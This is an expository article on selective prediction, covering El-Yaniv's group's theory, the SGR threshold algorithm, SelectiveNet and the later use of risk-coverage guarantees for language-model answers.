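# Ran El-Yaniv's students and the spread of selective prediction to language models

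## El-Yaniv's students and the idea of a predictor that may abstain

Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies predictors that may decline to answer. A program that reads medical scans might diagnose most patients and refer the rest to a doctor, in the hope that those are the cases it would have got wrong. Ran El-Yaniv, a professor of computer science at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, has worked on the subject with his students since about 2010. Three of the group's tools later appeared in research on large language models: SGR, an algorithm that picks a confidence threshold with a guaranteed error rate; SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns to predict and to abstain at the same time; and AURC, a score for how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. All three build on definitions from 2010 and an idea that was by then more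 than fifty years old.

### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a pair of functions, (f, g). The function f is an ordinary classifier that maps an input to a label, and g determines from the same input whether the system outputs that label or abstains. Usually g(x) is 1 (answer) or 0 (abstain), but it can also be the probability that the system answers. The construction also works when f predicts a number, so the broader term is selective predictor.

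Coverage is the share of inputs that the predictor answers, or E[g(x)], the average of g over all inputs. Selective risk is the error rate among those answered inputs:

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here y is the true label, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If g is 1 everywhere, selective risk is the ordinary error rate. A system can avoid all mistakes by making no predictions, with g equal to 0 everywhere, so neither selective risk nor coverage means much without the other.

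Most selective predictors in use get g from a confidence score, any number that ranks predictions from most to least likely to be correct. The system answers when the score exceeds a threshold. Moving the threshold changes both coverage and selective risk, and plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Suppose a model answers ten questions, and the answers ranked 4th, 8th and 10th by confidence are wrong.

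| Coverage | Wrong answers given | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 90% | 2 of 9 | 22.2% |
| 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| 70% | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| 60% | 1 of 6 | 16.7% |
| 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% |

Risk does not always fall as coverage shrinks. Dropping the least confident answer removes a mistake and lowers the risk, but dropping the next one removes a correct answer and raises it again. Between 70% and 40% coverage, the system drops three correct answers but keeps the confident mistake at rank 4, so risk climbs from 14.3% to 25%. A user who accepts a 15% error rate gets seven answers, while one who accepts no errors gets three. With a perfect ranking, the three mistakes would be at the bottom and the stricter user would also get seven answers.

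Ten answers are also a small sample, and three correct out of three is weak evidence about the next hundred. Coverage and selective risk depend on the whole distribution of inputs, which the learner does not know. El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore look for guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, selective risk is below one bound and coverage is above another.

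### Chow's reject option

The idea of a classifier that may refuse to decide goes back to Chow (1957), *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*. Chow, who worked for the Burroughs Corporation, was trying to read printed characters corrupted by worn type or noise in the machine. Chow assigned a loss to the consequences of each decision and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss, or alternatively the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. Since the rejection probability is one minus coverage, this relation is a clear ancestor of the risk-coverage curve.

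Chow's rule determines when a classifier should abstain, given a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-class version. With c = 0.2, the classifier answers "positive" when the probability of a positive is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. If an input has a 0.7 chance of being positive, for example, answering "positive" carries an average penalty of 0.3, while abstaining carries a penalty of 0.2. With more classes, the classifier abstains when the highest class probability falls below a threshold (*Classification with Reject Option*, 2025).

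The rule requires the true class probabilities, but a learner has only a finite sample. El-Yaniv and Wiener credit Chow with solving the problem for fully known distributions. They complain that most later authors attached reject mechanisms to particular learning methods, and that hardly anyone asked what the best possible trade-off between risk and coverage was.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) separates Chow's model, which assigns a penalty to abstention, from a "bounded-improvement" model, in which the user sets a limit on selective risk and maximizes coverage within it. A clinic that knows what a referral costs can use Chow's model, while one that must keep errors below 2% needs the bounded-improvement model. Pietraszek had a method for finding thresholds under such a limit in 2005, before the Technion work on it.

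### Answering only where every rule agrees

Yair Wiener, El-Yaniv's doctoral student and co-author, worked out the theory between 2010 and 2015. It starts from the extreme requirement that the predictor never be wrong when it answers. This is possible only if the labels are noise-free, meaning that some rule in the set under consideration (the hypothesis class) labels every input correctly. After training, many rules may still fit all the data. El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy takes any one of these rules as f and uses g to allow an answer only where they all agree. Because the correct rule is among them, any answer they all agree on is right.

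In a simple example, a learner has to find a cut-off on a number line, where inputs at or above the cut-off are positive and inputs below it are negative. The training data are a negative at 2 and a positive at 5, so any cut-off above 2 and up to 5 fits. All of these cut-offs label 1 as negative and 6 as positive, so the predictor answers at those points. They disagree about 4, which is positive if the cut-off is 3 and negative if it is 4.5. They also disagree about every other point between 2 and 5, so the predictor abstains on that whole interval. If inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, its coverage is 70% and its selective risk is zero.

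No predictor can answer on more points than this one and still be certain of zero risk. Suppose another predictor answers at 4. Whichever label it gives, some cut-off that fits the data gives the opposite label, and that cut-off may be the true one, so the predictor cannot be certain of zero risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove this for any hypothesis class. They also note that the optimal g does not come from a threshold on a confidence score, which was already the common method, and this result is at odds with much of the work that followed.

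How often will such a cautious predictor answer? For a finite class of |F| rules and m training examples, coverage is at least

1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 that comes to 92.8%, and with 10,000 examples to 99.3%. The price is in the term |F|. In ordinary noise-free learning the number of rules enters the bound only through its logarithm, whereas here it enters whole, and El-Yaniv and Wiener show that in the worst case no one can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

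Most classifiers of practical interest come from infinite classes, and there the guarantee can fail. El-Yaniv and Wiener's bad case uses straight-line classifiers and inputs that lie on two arcs bulging towards each other, with the true line passing between them. The region where all surviving lines agree touches each arc only at isolated points, so the predictor abstains on practically every new input and coverage is zero, however much data it has. But if the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds, coverage climbs towards 100% as the data grow. The good cases differ from the bad in what El-Yaniv and Wiener call the version space compression set size, which is the size of the smallest subset of the training examples that rules out the same classifiers as the full set. For a cut-off on a line it is never more than two, since only the highest negative example and the lowest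 positive one matter.

For linear classifiers, two tests are enough to check all the surviving rules at once. The first adds the new input to the training set as a positive example and checks whether a line can still separate the classes. The second does the same with the input as a negative example. If a line can separate the classes in both tests, the predictor abstains.

### Noisy labels and active learning

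Real labels are noisy, and often no rule in the class fits them all. Wiener and El-Yaniv therefore set a more modest goal in *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011) and, at greater length, in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (2015). Wherever the predictor answers, it should give the same label as the best rule in the class, meaning the one with the lowest error over the true distribution. Their low-error selective strategy, LESS, takes the rule with the fewest training errors as f, gathers every rule whose training error is within a fixed margin of f's, and answers only where they all agree. The margin is wide enough that, with high probability, the best rule is among them.

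This guarantee is weaker than zero risk. If the best rule is wrong on some inputs, the selective predictor makes the same mistakes when it answers on those inputs. The abstract that the Technion (2013) posted for Wiener's thesis seminar distinguishes estimation error, which comes from having too little data and which abstention can reduce to any level, from approximation error, which comes from the limits of the class and which abstention does not address.

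The margin is also very wide at ordinary sample sizes. For straight-line classifiers in the plane, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the 2015 formula gives a margin of roughly a third, so any line whose training error is within that margin of the best one can make the predictor abstain. Exact computation is hard too. For their experiments, Wiener and El-Yaniv used an approximation with support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier at the time. It trains twice for each new input, forcing a positive label once and a negative label once, and compares the training errors. A large difference means that one label fits the data much worse than the other. The practical version thus went back to comparing a score with a threshold, though the score had a stronger basis in theory. On medical classification problems, this score consistently beat the usual one, distance from the decision boundary.

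The approach also applies to predicting quantities. In *Pointwise Tracking the Optimal Regression Function*, El-Yaniv and Wiener predict only where the predictions of all the near-best regressors lie within a chosen ε of the fitted regressor's prediction. For linear least squares, they could compute this rule exactly and efficiently with standard matrix operations.

The region of disagreement is also useful in active learning, where inputs arrive without labels and the learner tries to request as few labels as possible. *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) shows that a good selective classifier yields a good active learner in the noise-free case. The label is already determined where the surviving rules agree, so the learner requests labels only where the predictor would abstain. In the cut-off example, those are the inputs between 2 and 5. If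 inputs fall evenly in that gap, each requested label shrinks it by a quarter to a half on average, so the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the precision wanted.

Wiener, Steve Hanneke and El-Yaniv developed this in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014), where the compression set size becomes the leading term in the number of labels a disagreement-based learner needs. Others in learning theory also studied this quantity. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) equates it with the empirical teaching dimension for rules inside the class. That dimension measures how few examples are enough to determine a rule. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2019) studied the same link between abstention and active learning with noisy labels.

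### Who worked on what

El-Yaniv's page at the Technion lists his students' theses, and ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine learning papers, lists 56 of his publications from 1997 to 2026. Together, the two lists show fairly well who did the work on abstention.

| Student | Thesis, or status on El-Yaniv's page | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Yair Wiener | PhD 2013, *Theoretical Foundations of Selective Prediction* | Theory of abstention |
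| Dmitry Pidan | MSc 2013, *Selective Prediction with Hidden Markov Models* | Abstention in financial forecasts |
| Roei Gelbhart | MSc 2017, *On the Relationship Between Selective Prediction and Active Learning* | Abstention and active learning |
| Yonatan Geifman | PhD 2019, *Selective Prediction and Its Applications in Deep Neural Networks* | SGR, SelectiveNet, AURC |
| Ido Galil | PhD candidate | Confidence scores of 523 image classifiers |
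| Shani Goren | MSc candidate | Abstention with a hierarchy of classes |
| Ron Begleiter | MSc 2005, *Can Theory Meet Practice in Sequence Prediction?*; PhD 2013, *Active Learning: Theory and Practice* | Sequence prediction, active learning |
| Dmitry Pechyony | PhD 2009, *Theory and Practice of Transductive Learning* | Transductive learning |

Pidan's project was the most applied of the early ones. It used hidden Markov models, which treat a sequence, such as a price series, as observations produced by a system moving between unseen states. Pidan compared two ways of abstaining from a forecast of the short-term trend. The first followed Chow and abstained when the forecast was ambiguous. The second identified states in which the model predicted badly and abstained whenever the model was in one of them. In the 2011 Technion seminar abstract, Pidan reported that abstaining by state worked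 better.

Geifman applied this theory to deep learning in three papers published with El-Yaniv between 2017 and 2019. The papers introduced SGR, SelectiveNet and AURC, and Guy Uziel, another doctoral student, co-wrote one of them. Galil and Goren later worked with these tools.

Begleiter and Pechyony belong to the same group but were not the main contributors to the work on abstention. Begleiter's papers with El-Yaniv are about predicting the next symbol in a sequence and lossless compression, and Begleiter's doctoral thesis is on active learning, which is related to Wiener's subject. Pechyony studied transductive learning, in which the learner is given in advance the exact unlabelled inputs it will have to label. That work produced error bounds for transductive learning and a paper with Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory.

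### The group and language models

El-Yaniv's page still describes him as chief scientist of Deci, a company he founded with Geifman and Jonathan Elial to make neural networks cheaper to run, but NVIDIA bought Deci in May 2024 and dissolved it as a separate company. El-Yaniv has kept his university post. Technion's *The Israeli Startup Deci, Acquired By Nvidia, Is Accelerating The Company's Growth* (2025) calls him a faculty member, and a paper from the same year lists his affiliations as Technion and NVIDIA. The page also lists Galil and Goren as current students, but because it is out of date, it is poor evidence of where either of them is now.

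The Deci connection explains most of the work Geifman, Galil and El-Yaniv have done on language models. All three co-wrote *Puzzle* and *FFN Fusion*, both from 2025, as did two of El-Yaniv's former master's students, Izhak Golan and Mohammed Dabbah. Neither paper is about abstention. *Puzzle* searches for an architecture that needs less computation and trains its parts to imitate the original model. *FFN Fusion* lets layers that normally run one after another run in parallel. According to Globes' *Israeli startup Deci.ai accelerates Nvidia's growth*, the Deci team's method cut a 70-billion-parameter model to 49 billion for Nvidia.

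Guy Bar-Shalom, a doctoral student in Haggai Maron's research group at the Technion, works on detecting when language models go wrong and is co-supervised by El-Yaniv, according to Technion's *Faculty Pride* (2026). *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025), which El-Yaniv co-wrote, starts from the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each step. Earlier detectors mostly used only the probability of the token that the model produced. But a probability of 0.5 can mean different things depending on whether the other half is on a single alternative or spread over many. The paper's detector, LOS-Net, is a small network that reads the 1,000 highest probabilities at each step, together with the probability and rank of the chosen token, and scores how likely the whole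 answer is to be wrong.

They measured LOS-Net's performance by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 50, and a perfect detector scores 100. On film-review sentiment with the model Mistral 7B, LOS-Net reached 94.7, against 62 for the best method that needed no training. On questions about film roles with Llama 3 8B, the margin was small, 77.4 against 75. A LOS-Net trained on one language model did not beat simple probability scores on another until it had some further training on the second. The output could serve as a confidence score for a selective predictor, but the paper does not build one.

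*LEMON*, a 2026 paper by Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues without El-Yaniv as an author, describes a monitor that reads a model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The order of a model's attention heads doesn't affect the monitor's score, so it can score models it wasn't trained on. It scores text as the model generates it, so the system can stop once a hallucination looks likely and show the user only what came before. Varying the stopping threshold gives a risk-coverage curve, for which *LEMON* cites El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 paper. The area under the curve, where lower is better, averaged 8.9 for the better version of the monitor and 12.3 for a score built from token probabilities. LEMON had the lowest area in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task, but the six models tested were small and mostly old, with 3 to 13 billion parameters. In *LEMON*,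 coverage means the share of generated content that reaches the user, whereas El-Yaniv and Wiener used it to mean the share of inputs that get an answer.

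## Choosing a confidence threshold that guarantees an error rate

A confidence threshold that keeps the error rate below a target on a labelled sample can still exceed that target on new data. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated the obvious rule, which ranks the sample by confidence and accepts as many answers as possible while the observed error rate among accepted answers (the selective risk) stays below the target. With 200 labelled examples and a 5% limit, the error rate on new data exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. The rule tends to select thresholds at which the sample has few errors by chance, so the sample's error rate tends to underestimate the rate on new data.

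SGR, short for Selection with Guaranteed Risk, leaves a margin for that luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, designed it for a network that has already finished training. The user supplies a confidence score, m labelled examples, a target r* for selective risk, and a probability δ of missing the target. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It sorts the labelled examples by confidence.
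2. It puts the threshold at the middle example and counts the accepted examples and the errors among them.
3. From those two counts it computes an upper bound on the true selective risk.
4. If the bound is below r*, it tries a looser threshold, halfway along the remaining examples on that side. Otherwise it tries a stricter one.
5. After k = log₂ m steps, rounded up, it returns the last threshold and its bound.

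With n accepted examples and e errors, the bound is the value b that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k

The left-hand side is the probability that a predictor with a true error rate of b makes e errors or fewer on n examples. If the true rate were higher than b, the probability of seeing e errors or fewer would be less than δ/k. The bound can fail at any of the k steps, so each step gets an equal share, δ/k, of the total allowed failure probability δ.

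With 1,000 labelled answers and 95% confidence, the search has 10 steps, and each may fail with probability 0.05/10, or 0.5%. If the first threshold accepts 500 answers and none are wrong, the equation reduces to (1 − b)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.005, so the bound b is about 1.05%. If five were wrong, an observed error rate of 1%, the bound would be about 2.8%. A user with a 2% target would therefore move to a looser threshold in the first case and a stricter one in the second.

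This binomial bound, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the tightest available for a single fixed predictor. Looser formulas can require much more data. Zhou and Wang calculate how many accepted answers, all correct, are needed to certify an error rate of at most 10% when a 10% failure probability is divided over 200 thresholds. The exact bound requires 73, while Hoeffding's inequality, a common shortcut, requires 380, more than the whole sample.

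### Softmax response and the 2017 results

Geifman and El-Yaniv used softmax response (SR), the highest class score in the network's final layer, as a confidence score. They compared SR, which needs only one run of the network, with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off and treats variation in the winning class's score as uncertainty. The two produced nearly identical risk-coverage curves on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, SR had an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, while dropout had more than 20% at the same coverage.

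SR predates Geifman and El-Yaniv's work. They call it folklore and credit papers from 1995 and 2000. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel used the same score independently, in a paper that Geifman and El-Yaniv do not cite. Language researchers often call the score MaxProb, and Varshney and Baral (2023), in *Post-Abstention*, credit it to Hendrycks and Gimpel. A language model paper that sets a threshold on the highest probability therefore does not necessarily draw on work from El-Yaniv's group.

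Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ at 0.1% and tested each threshold on images that the search had not used. Their CIFAR-10 network got 6.5% of images wrong when it answered everything. With a 1% error target, it answered 78.6% of the images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong. On ImageNet they guaranteed 2% top-5 error, which counts a prediction as wrong only if the true label is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes. At that target, ResNet-50 reached 59.35% coverage and the older VGG-16 reached 53.5%. When the 2% target applied to the top guess alone, ResNet-50's coverage fell to 25.9%. All the test error rates they report were within their bounds.

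### Does the proof cover thresholds picked from the data?

The theorem behind SGR states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every step of the search. The published proof sketch has a gap, because it relies on a binomial bound for a predictor fixed before anyone looks at the labels, while SGR uses the same labels to choose its thresholds and to test them. The first threshold nearly meets the condition, since it is always in the middle of the ranking. But the errors counted there determine whether the search moves up or down, and by the tenth step the threshold could be almost anywhere among the 1,000 examples. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which uses SGR to identify molecules from mass spectra, states that the bound is for a fixed threshold and then applies it throughout the same search.

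The guarantee still holds if the user fixes the candidate thresholds in advance and the true selective risk never falls as coverage grows. The ideal search path loosens at every safe threshold and tightens at every unsafe one. If a search wrongly rejects a safe threshold, it moves on to stricter ones, which are also safe. It can therefore settle on an unsafe threshold only by wrongly passing one on the ideal path. That path contains at most ten thresholds, each with at most a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly, so the total chance of choosing an unsafe threshold is still at most 5%, as long as the user keeps the last threshold that passed. The argument fails if the true risk sometimes falls as coverage grows, as it can when a model makes very confident mistakes.

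There are ways to avoid relying on that condition. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) describes bounds that hold at all candidate thresholds at once, the simplest of which divides δ by the number of candidates. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, also describe choosing the threshold on one labelled set and testing it once on another. If half of the 1,000 answers are accepted and none are wrong, the bounds at 95% confidence are:

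| How the threshold is chosen | Error-free answers behind the bound | Failure probability per check | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 500 | 5% | 0.60% |
| SGR, 10 steps | 500 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Chosen on one half of the data, tested on the other | 250 | 5% | 1.19% |
| Any of 1,000 thresholds | 500 | 0.005% | 1.96% |

Splitting the data has little downside here and closes the gap in the proof. It also worked better in an experiment by Bourigault and colleagues. Their system trusted an answer to a maths problem if the proof checker Lean could verify enough of the evidence for it. They had 151 problems for calibration, 125 candidate rules and a 15% error target. Dividing δ over all the rules certified no rule in any of 20 random partitions of the data, while using separate sets certified one in 12 of them. Improving the evidence helped more than changing the method. With a stronger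 tool for translating problems into Lean, the stricter method succeeded in 17 of 20 partitions and accepted about 48% of problems, with 98% accuracy.

### From image labels to written answers

SGR also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A question-answering study by Varshney and Baral shows how much this matters. They name Kamath and colleagues (2020), who worked on calibration, and Xin and colleagues (2021), who changed training to discourage confident errors, among those who brought selective prediction to language tasks. Their own study uses the pair (f, g) and the risk-coverage curve but no guaranteed threshold. It tests a very small language model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. At a confidence threshold of 0.68, the model answered 47.9% of new SQuAD questions and got 15.4% of those wrong. At the same threshold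 on HotpotQA, a dataset it had not trained on, it answered 49.3% of questions but got 58.3% of those wrong, so a guarantee calculated on SQuAD would not have held there.

SGR also requires each labelled answer to be marked right or wrong, which is harder for written answers than for image labels because two correct sentences may share few words. In *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, Jeong, Kim and Park (2025) found that when a program counted as correct only if it matched the reference solution, the selective predictor answered fewer than 1% of problems on each of four datasets. They instead ran the programs on automatically generated tests. For open-ended questions, *COIN*, by Wang, Duan and colleagues, counts an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.7 on an automatic scale. They also try checking whether one answer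 logically implies the other, and using a language model as judge.

The guarantee covers errors only as the chosen test defines them. In Jeong and colleagues' main experiments, a program passes if it gives the right output on at least 65% of generated inputs, so a program with a serious bug can count as correct.

### Confidence scores for language models

SGR's bound makes no assumption about the quality of the confidence score. A poor score costs coverage, and if it is bad enough, no useful threshold meets the target. Researchers mostly use four kinds of score with language models:

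- **Token likelihood** combines the probabilities that the model gave to each token of its answer. Adding up their logarithms penalizes long answers, so many researchers take the average.
- **Entropy over sampled answers** measures how much the answers vary when the model responds to the same question several times. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning first, so that rewordings do not count as disagreement.
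- **Stated confidence** is a number or phrase that the model gives when asked how sure it is. Its reliability depends heavily on the wording of the request.
- **Self-checking** shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of "True" as the score.

No confidence score works best for every model and dataset. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) compared self-checking with average token likelihood by AUC. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, self-checking raised the AUC for Qwen-7B from 55.5 to 88.6. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, it lowered the AUC for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B from 61.4 to 49.4. Summed token likelihood, which needs no extra run of the model, was often the better choice on TruthfulQA.

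Sampling several answers does not always help. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tested ways of deciding which maths problems Qwen3-4B could solve. They scored each method by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the decisions to answer and to hand over. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, compared with 0.78 for agreement among five sampled answers and 0.75 for semantic entropy over five answers.

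Entropy thresholds can fail to meet low error targets. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models on general and biomedical questions. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge dataset, many of Qwen3-4B's answers had practically zero entropy because the model gave the same answer every time, and some of those answers were wrong. A threshold must accept or reject these answers together, so if 10% of them are wrong, no entropy threshold can get the error rate down to 5% unless the model abstains on everything. On biomedical questions with Ministral 8B, entropy-based scores could not keep errors below 15% at any useful coverage.

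Phillips and colleagues added a correctness probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer will be right. This usually improved the trade-off between risk and coverage, but it did not reliably help semantic entropy meet error targets on the hardest medical dataset. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and gave short answers, so larger models may behave differently. Some of the overshoot occurred because Phillips and colleagues chose thresholds by observed error alone. A binomial bound would have replaced much of that overshoot with abstentions, but it could not have separated right answers from wrong ones.

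### Guarantees for language models

Jeong and colleagues' method for code is based directly on SGR. It scores each program by average token likelihood, computes the binomial bound, and divides δ by log₂ of the number of labelled problems, just as SGR does. It then adds 5 percentage points to the bound, because a finite set of tests can misjudge a program. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 43.1% of the problems in one Python dataset wrong when it answered all of them. With a 30% error target and 90% confidence, the selective version answered 33.7% of the problems and got 22.4% of those wrong. Leaving out the 5 points raised coverage to 46.3%, but the error rate then exceeded the target too often. The proof relies on the earlier work on selective prediction, so the question about thresholds picked from the data applies to it too.

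Similar procedures came from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that developed separately. Basic conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains a correct one with a chosen probability. It assumes that the labelled and new examples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Later work extended the approach to other kinds of error, including mistakes among accepted answers.

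COIN looks much like SGR. It ranks answers by uncertainty, computes the same binomial bound and picks the loosest threshold that passes. But Wang and colleagues credit conformal prediction and a related framework called learn-then-test, and they cite no paper by El-Yaniv. With Qwen2.5-14B on multiple-choice common-sense questions and a 15% limit on the error rate, COIN kept 85% of the correct answers, 36 percentage points more than an earlier conformal method.

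COIN tests each threshold at the full δ instead of dividing δ between them. Its formula accepts a threshold only if every stricter one also passes, which is valid when the thresholds are fixed in advance. An unsafe threshold can then be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes by luck, which happens with probability at most δ. Taken literally, the formula would reject every threshold, because the strictest ones accept too few answers to pass. Certifying a 5% limit at 95% confidence takes at least 59 answers with no errors. In practice, Wang and colleagues take the loosest threshold that passes and rely on risk rising fairly steadily with coverage, much as SGR has to.

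In *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers then accepted a weaker guarantee so that the model could answer more questions. LEC's error limit holds on average over all the labelled samples a user might have drawn, whereas SGR aims for a limit that holds for at least 95% of those samples. LEC accepts a threshold if the number of errors plus one is no more than the target rate times the number of accepted answers. If 500 answers are accepted and none are wrong, LEC can guarantee a 0.2% error rate, while SGR can guarantee only 1.05%. With LLaMA-3.2-3B and a 5% target, LEC kept 19.6% of the correct answers and COIN kept 11.9%. *LEC* doesn't cite any El-Yaniv papers either.

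Its proof also assumes that the labelled examples and the new one are still exchangeable after the labels have been used to choose the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) studies selective classification as a case where risk can both rise and fall along the ranking. Its analysis depends on how often the running error rate crosses a narrow band around the target.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) cite El-Yaniv's papers for the definitions of selective prediction but credit the binomial threshold to conformal risk control, although SGR had used it in 2017. They warn that a limit on the overall error rate can hide a much higher rate among, say, hard questions. When they used a single threshold and the mix of questions changed, the error rate exceeded the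 limit in up to 47% of trials. Their method sets separate thresholds for groups defined by features such as topic and difficulty, and divides δ between the groups. On ARC-Challenge it had no violations in 500 trials with either Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, some models abstained on every question.

Guaranteeing an error rate is harder still for groups missing from the labelled data. When Zhou and Wang simulated new inputs from unseen groups, thresholds with valid bounds exceeded their error limits in 9% to 30% of trials, where the theory allowed 10%. Using the strictest threshold from any known group brought violations back below 10% of trials, but with a 10% error limit it cut coverage from 62% to 2%. Even then, there is no guarantee on the error rate for an unseen group.

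## SelectiveNet and training models to abstain

Methods such as SGR add a threshold to a network that was trained to get every input right, including those it will later decline. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, argue that this wastes effort. They give the example of an exam with ten questions, one per topic, where each student must answer any five. Alice, who studies only the five easiest topics, can expect a better grade than Bob, who studies all ten. With SelectiveNet, the user chooses a coverage in advance, and training likewise concentrates on the inputs that the network will answer.

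### Three heads and one loss

SelectiveNet has a shared body, which can be any standard architecture, and three output heads. The prediction head, f, gives the label. The selection head, g, gives a number between 0 and 1, and the system answers when that number is at least 0.5. The auxiliary head, h, also predicts the label but is used only during training.

For a target coverage c and m training examples, training minimizes

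L = α · [ Σ g(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) / Σ g(xᵢ) + λ · max(0, c − ĉ)² ] + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) / m

ĉ is the average of g over the examples, which is the network's current coverage. For classification, ℓ is cross-entropy, a smooth loss that grows as the probability of the true label falls. The first fraction is the selective risk weighted by g, so an example with g = 0.1 counts a tenth as much as one with g = 1. Training could shrink this fraction by pushing g towards 0 for all but a few easy examples. The squared penalty stops that, and it applies only when coverage is below the target. With λ = 32, the value Geifman and El-Yaniv used, coverage one percentage point below the target adds 0.0032 to the bracket, and coverage ten points below adds 0.32.

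Without the auxiliary head, the network would settle on a fraction c of the training set before it had learned useful low-level features, and would overfit to the wrong subset. The loss for h gives every example equal weight, so the shared body keeps learning from all of them. Geifman and El-Yaniv call the head essential, though they publish no results for a network without it. They set α to 0.5 throughout and did not tune it.

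Coverage on new data still misses the target. With a 75% target on CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet answered 80.2% of test images, and a softmax response threshold chosen on the training images did worse, answering 64.2%. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore reset the threshold on g after training. They run the network on a fresh set of inputs and choose the threshold so that a share c of the scores exceeds it. This needs no labels, because coverage depends only on how often the system answers. With n fresh inputs, coverage is within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 inputs and 95% confidence, that is about two percentage points. The bound holds for all thresholds at once, so choosing the threshold from the same inputs doesn't weaken the guarantee, whereas it might with SGR. The guarantee applies only to coverage, so a user who needs a limit on errors still has to run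 SGR on labelled data.

### What SelectiveNet achieved

For the main comparison, Geifman and El-Yaniv trained SelectiveNet on CIFAR-10 using the body of VGG-16, an older image classifier. They also trained an ordinary network with the same body for softmax response and Monte Carlo dropout, the two methods it was compared with.

| Coverage | SelectiveNet error | Softmax response error | Monte Carlo dropout error |
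|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 95% | 4.16% | 4.55% | 4.58% |
| 90% | 2.43% | 2.89% | 2.92% |
| 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% | 1.08% |
| 70% | 0.32% | 0.42% | 0.43% |

At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet's error rate was about a quarter lower than that of softmax response. On a test set of 10,000 images, SelectiveNet would make roughly 22 mistakes in 7,000 answers and softmax response roughly 29. The gain was larger on cat and dog photographs, where SelectiveNet's error rate at 80% coverage was 0.35%, compared with 0.68% for softmax response. On photographs of house numbers, SelectiveNet had no advantage at 95% coverage and a small one at lower coverage.

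SelectiveNet also works when the network predicts a quantity. Softmax response is unavailable in that case because the network has no softmax layer. On a dataset about the strength of concrete, SelectiveNet's squared error at 70% coverage was 27.9, compared with 33.7 for dropout, which needed 200 runs of the network per prediction. The paper's text gives the advantage as 27% to 30%, but its table shows at most 17%.

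Each target coverage c needs its own trained model because c is part of the loss. Geifman and El-Yaniv checked how much this matters by training models for one coverage and resetting their thresholds for another. The model trained for 80% had 2.40% error at 90% coverage, no worse than the 2.43% of the model trained for 90%. Larger changes in coverage hurt accuracy more. The model trained for 90% had 0.51% error at 70% coverage, worse than softmax response on an ordinary network.

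### Adding an "abstain" class

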